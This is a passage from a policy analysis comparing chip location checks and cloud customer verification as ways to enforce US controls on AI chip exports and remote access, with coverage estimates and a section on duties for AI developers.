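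The Texas case is a bigger one. A GPU that stays in Texas is never exported, so the rule does not apply to it. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a response to evasion through data centers "in third countries". But a Chinese company that loses its GPUs in Singapore could try to rent some in Texas. The provider there might refuse, but it would probably not need a license under this rule. The 2024 proposal would have required the Texas provider to verify the customer, but not to turn it away.

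A law that combined the two triggers would leave fewer gaps. It could cover any cloud provider based in the United States and any foreign provider that uses chips under US jurisdiction. It would still not cover a Chinese provider that uses Ascend chips, unless BIS could enforce its claim of jurisdiction over them.

### Weaknesses on any chip

False identities are the most obvious problem. When BIS first asked for comments on customer checks in 2021, some respondents predicted that malicious users would know how to get around them. This objection is strong for a hacker who needs one cheap server for a week, but weaker for AI training. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 760 of them cost about $13 million a year, and a provider can reasonably ask where a new customer gets that much money. The 2024 proposal included the source of payment in its customer checks for a similar reason.

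A customer using a false name is easier to catch than a shell company with real documents and hidden backers, or a customer that spreads its rentals among many providers. When rentals are spread out, each provider sees only a modest account and can't combine it with the others, whatever chips it runs. A regulator could combine the accounts if providers reported customers well below the licensing threshold, but it would then hold records on many ordinary businesses.

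Providers can also see only part of what customers do with the chips, partly because of privacy protections in systems such as Amazon's Nitro and Google's TPU 8tx. This hardly affects a threshold based on TPP, because the provider can count the chips without looking at the data, but it is a major problem for the November rule's exemption for recommendation systems. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the exemption as covering online shops and social media companies. For example, a Chinese video company could rent 5,000 GPUs to recommend videos and use them to train a language model at night.

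The provider would have some evidence from how the chips are used. Large training runs usually keep thousands of chips busy for weeks and send heavy traffic between them, while the load from a recommendation service tends to follow its users' waking hours. But recommendation models need training too, and a customer could imitate the expected pattern. The exemption would be safer if the customer had to declare its workload and let an outside auditor check a sample. BIS recognized a version of this problem in 2024, when it asked which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a large model.

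Customers can respond to strict checks by moving to another provider. Some of the 2021 commenters told BIS that its planned powers to restrict foreign accounts would send business to foreign cloud companies. That criticism was fair under the 2024 proposal, because those companies would have had no duty to check anyone. The November rule largely fixes this for providers with Nvidia GPUs or TPUs, since it covers them wherever they are based. Stan reports that Commerce may also impose import restrictions and new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. These threats give a friendly government a reason to cooperate, but they would have little effect on a Chinese provider serving Chinese customers from its own data centers.

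The cost of verification depends on how many customers a provider has to check. BIS estimated that the 2024 proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, though it reached the higher figure by assuming that every US telecom reseller also sells cloud services. It expected an operations manager to need about two weeks to design a program and up to another two weeks for each update, plus a few days of a lawyer's time. Those costs are small for Amazon. Checking every new foreign account, including free trials, would cost more. Such checks made sense for catching hackers but are unnecessary for overseeing AI. A rule limited to customers who rent, say, 100 or more H100s would cover far fewer accounts, and its threshold would still be well below the 760 H100s at which a foreign data center needs a license.

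The same limit would help with privacy. Some commenters in 2021 wanted any rule to be consistent with European and Californian privacy law, and Caixin Global reports that the tech industry has privacy concerns about the Remote Access Security Act. The 2024 proposal would have let only people who needed the records see them, and BIS argued that privacy law either did not protect the information or made exceptions for collecting it. That may not satisfy a European company that doesn't want the US government to know who owns it. But a company renting hundreds of accelerators already gives its provider much of this information to get a contract, and the provider can verify who owns the company and count the chips it rents without reading its data.

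## Testing both approaches on the same five data centers

Whether a US rule covers a data center depends largely on whether anyone exported its chips and whether its operator rents them out. The cases below differ on these two points. The middle column assumes that the Chip Security Act passes in its June 2026 form.

| Case | Chip-level mechanism | Customer verification |
|---|---|---|
| Google trains its own model on TPUs in the United States | not required, because nobody exports the chips | does not apply, because Google has no customer |
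| A foreign start-up rents Trainium from Amazon in the United States | not required, because nobody exports the chips | possible now, but apparently no US rule in force requires a full identity check |
| A Malaysian company owns US-designed accelerators for its own use | required, because someone exported the chips | does not apply after the sale, because the company rents to nobody |
| A Malaysian state-linked cloud rents out Ascends to local customers | needs Huawei's help, or inspections that Malaysia allows | possible on any chip, but depends on Malaysian law |
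| A Chinese company rents Ascends from a cloud in China | only Beijing could require it | only Beijing could require it, and the records would stay in China |

### What decides each case

Google's training run involves neither an export nor a customer, so neither approach covers it, however large the model. That would change if Google exported the TPUs, for example to Finland, or rented them to a customer such as Anthropic. Even a perfect location function would only confirm that the TPUs were in Iowa.

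Amazon does have a customer, and it can identify the start-up without knowing anything about Trainium's security features. The weakness is in the law. Suppose the start-up has a Chinese parent and rents 5,000 Trainium2 chips, more than four times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The rental would need a license if the chips were in Amazon's Singapore data center, but probably not if they were in Oregon.

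The Malaysian company's chips were exported, but the company has no cloud customers. It would need a US license to receive the chips, and BIS also expects exporters to investigate whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls the buyer. This is a kind of customer check made at the time of sale. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, finds that such checks work well before export but cannot serve as continuous monitoring. If the company later sold its accelerators to a smuggler, a location check or an inspection would be the main way to find out. Nvidia's new location requirement would not help, because it applies to neoclouds and this company does not rent out its chips.

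BIS's claim that Ascends are subject to US law matters less for the Malaysian cloud than it seems. The November rule counts only computing power supplied to companies from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries, so local customers would not count toward the threshold. Malaysia could, without Huawei's help, require the cloud to identify its customers. If Malaysia buys the chips, it could also require inspections in the purchase contract.

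In the Chinese case, Beijing controls both the chips and the customer records. If the same Chinese company rented H100s in Malaysia, the November rule could apply. Washington can therefore restrict the company's computing abroad while learning almost nothing about its computing in China.

### How much computing power each approach could reach

No published figure shows how much of the world's computing power each approach covers, but Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough calculation. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent of computing power is in the United States, 10 percent in China and 18 percent elsewhere.

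The calculation assumes that:

- these location shares, which cover chips added since 2022, hold for the whole stock;
- all accelerators outside the United States and China are US-designed and powerful enough for the controlled categories;
- providers verify every customer that rents accelerators, however few;
- US rules reach no rentals by Chinese providers.

It also needs the share of each owner's capacity that goes to outside customers. The ownership figures, for the end of 2025, come from Epoch AI, but the rental shares are assumptions:

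| Owner | Share of world total | Assumed share rented out | Rented capacity, as a share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 20–50% | 5–12.5% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 46% | 40–70% | 18–32% |
| Other owners outside China | 24% | 40–80% | 10–19% |
| Chinese companies | 5% | left out | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 33–64% |

Google is unlikely to rent out much more than half of its computing power, because Google DeepMind probably uses between 20 and 50 percent of it and search, advertising and other products also need some. In the second group, Oracle mainly rents out its chips, while Meta has no cloud business. The third group includes neoclouds, which rent out nearly everything; research laboratories and companies that mostly use their own chips; and many national AI projects. Epoch AI estimates that these projects accounted for about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales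 in 2025 and that companies, not governments, own most of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic alone used about 15 percent of the world total at the end of 2025 and rented nearly all of it. The overall rented share must therefore be higher, and a third is a plausible low estimate.

Between about a third and two thirds of the capacity outside China is therefore rented. Applying this range to the location figures gives the reach of different rules:

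| Rule | Share of world computing power |
|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips | 5–18% |
| Location checks on every US-designed chip, including those in the United States | about 95% or more |
| The November 2026 rule on data centers abroad | 6–12% |
| Customer verification by every provider outside China | 33–64% |
| The Chip Security Act plus customer verification by every provider outside China | 42–66% |

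Location checks would cover the full 18 percent in the first row only if every exported chip had one. But the Chip Security Act would also let American companies certify their own chips. If they operated three quarters of the capacity abroad and certified all of it, location checks would cover only about 5 percent. The last row counts certified chips as covered.

The 95 percent figure excludes only Chinese-designed chips. Reaching it would require a new law covering chips that never leave the United States, and many chips already in use may lack a suitable key.

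These figures show where a rule would apply, not how many violations it would catch. They also mix two sets of estimates that give China different shares, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. Even so, the two approaches together would probably leave at least a third of the world's computing power uncovered. Most of the uncovered computing power would come from American companies using their own chips in the United States.

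The most important missing figure is the share of their computing power that the hyperscalers rent out. Uncertainty about it accounts for about 21 of the 31 points between the low and high estimates of rented capacity. Epoch AI calls even the ranking of the hyperscalers' three main uses (cloud rental, internal AI laboratories and their own products) "quite unclear". A regulator could remove most of this uncertainty by asking Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for one percentage each. For location checks, the main missing information is who operates the accelerators abroad. Epoch AI's ownership data do not show which country an owner's chips are in.

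### A chip's place or a customer's identity

| | Location verification | Customer verification |
|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | roughly where a chip is | who rents the chips and who owns that customer |
| Chips already installed | needs a suitable key and usually new software | can start with existing account records |
| Who pays | designers, chip owners and whoever investigates | mainly cloud providers and their customers |
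| How failure shows | a late reply or none, but a copied key may leave no sign | often no sign until someone exposes a false identity |

Supporters of location checks like that the checks reveal little. One told AI Frontiers that a timing check would show "nothing about what's going on inside the chip", and not even exactly where the chip was. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, citing CSET. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Johor Bahru from Singapore. Customer verification collects more sensitive information, including who owns a company and how much computing power it buys. Neither approach shows what model a customer is training.

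Avellar therefore treats the use of the chips as a separate question. An exporter could compare a buyer's stated plans with public records of its business, and cloud providers could do the same with their customers. This might have raised questions about the Indian pharmaceutical company through which more than 8,000 chips went to Russia. It would be less useful against an AI company that misreported which model it was training.

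Customer verification can start sooner than chip-level mechanisms on chips that are already installed. Ansari rates the use of providers' billing and hardware records as "currently deployable". Identity checks are rated "near-term" because providers would need to coordinate to catch customers that split their rentals across several of them.

Location checks will take longer. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has given no start date for requiring neoclouds outside the United States to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. The Chip Security Act would at first leave out most chips already abroad, but if capacity abroad keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips exported after the rule takes effect will provide 60 percent of it after one year (1 − 1/2.5) and 84 percent after two.

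Nvidia's software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), but neoclouds still have to install and run it. The public would pay for most investigations of suspicious results. Avellar notes that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. Private auditors accredited by BIS could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet. Under customer verification, the cloud company pays for the checks and loses the business of customers it turns away.

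A failed location check is easier to notice than a front company with genuine documents, because a missing reply gives investigators a particular chip to look for, while the front company looks like any other customer. Providers can look for suspicious patterns in how customers use their chips, and Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. If the software were wrong equally often about training and ordinary workloads, 1,000 ordinary workloads would produce about 50 false alarms. That accuracy was also measured under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work.

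Much chip smuggling can go unnoticed under current enforcement, which uses neither approach. According to Epoch AI, indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, less than half of its median estimate of the total.

### Why combine them?

The main argument for choosing only one approach is that BIS has few investigators, and each new system would give them more leads to follow. If BIS could run only one, the choice would depend on which problem mattered most to it. Location checks are better suited to addressing smuggling, and customer verification to addressing remote use. For general oversight of AI, customer verification is the better first step because it could cover more computing power and start sooner.

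But each approach misses something the other can find. Location checks miss remote use, and a neocloud's accurate customer records may look normal even if it sells some of its GPUs to a smuggler.

In a report on smuggling, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended combining three measures. Chip companies would investigate their buyers more thoroughly, BIS would require notice when controlled chips were exported or changed owners, and designers would add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. The notices would also help with location checks, because BIS would know which company should have each chip.

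Like CSET, Avellar would follow up suspicious timing checks with inspections, but would also allow inspections by video. Video inspections cost less than site visits, but the owner could stage one or fake the video with AI. Timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, so the buyer's identity matters most at that stage. Avellar accepts that smugglers could evade any of these methods, but a method can still be worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive.

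Nvidia has begun to combine the two approaches on its own. Besides requiring location checks, it now asks neoclouds, before allocating GPUs, for lists of their customers and the capacity each one needs, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). The account comes from The Information, and Nvidia declined to comment.

Comparing the two sets of records could reveal more than either alone. Suppose a neocloud has 4,000 GPUs, but its listed customers use only 2,500. The other 1,500 may be idle, in use by an unlisted customer, or gone. If all 4,000 pass a location check, smuggling becomes unlikely, and Nvidia can ask who is using the other 1,500.

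Nvidia's own limits on Chinese customers may be looser than the government's. Stan (2026) reports that Nvidia told cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies (*Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). A neocloud with 10,000 H100s could comply and still rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the number at which the November rule requires a license. The report came out about two weeks before BIS released that rule, and Martin writes that Nvidia now plans to apply the government's remote access rules to GPU servers worldwide.

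A private system also gives Nvidia a lot of information about its customers' businesses, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in the results. The system does not cover TPUs, Trainium or Ascends. CSET proposes that an independent organization run the location servers, which would reduce the conflict of interest. The same organization could hold the customer lists. If it also accepted records from Google and Amazon, a regulator could compare providers regardless of which chips they used.

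### Duties on AI developers

Even together, the two approaches don't cover Google's training run in Iowa. A rule could instead apply to the company that develops the model, whether or not it owns the chips. The European Union's AI Act does this for general-purpose models. If a model passes the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. Google would reach that threshold in just over three days if it trained a model on 40,000 TPU v7s with 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization.

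The United States also had reporting requirements for developers under an October 2023 executive order, which the government has since repealed. Ansari describes a separate threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for large computing clusters with fast networking. About 101,000 H100s or 43,000 TPU v7s would reach it counting 16-bit operations, and half as many would counting 8-bit operations.

The main argument for developer duties is that they apply to the company that decides what to train and how to test it. A cloud provider can usually count chips and hours but does not know what the finished model can do. Developer duties would also treat Google DeepMind the same way as OpenAI and Anthropic.

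Their main weakness is that regulators depend on what developers tell them. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check reported training totals, and Britain relies on voluntary cooperation. Developers can also build capable models with less training of their own, for example by fine-tuning an existing model or training a small model on a larger model's answers. Fixed thresholds also become outdated, and some researchers already want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶.

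An auditor could compare a developer's report with its chip inventory and electricity records. These records set an upper limit on how much computing the developer could have done, so the auditor might detect a report that was ten times too low. A 20 percent understatement would be much harder to find, because the same chips may also run finished models. Customer verification could help when the developer rents its chips, since the provider would have separate records of how many chips the developer used and for how long. For Google's own TPUs, an auditor would need access to Google's internal records.

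Duties on developers would not replace location checks for the Malaysian company. If it only runs models that others have trained, it has no training run to report, and its accelerators could still end up in China. In the Chinese case, the EU could impose duties on a developer that offered its model in Europe, even if it trained the model on Ascends. But European regulators would need the developer's cooperation, or Beijing's, to check what happened in the data center.
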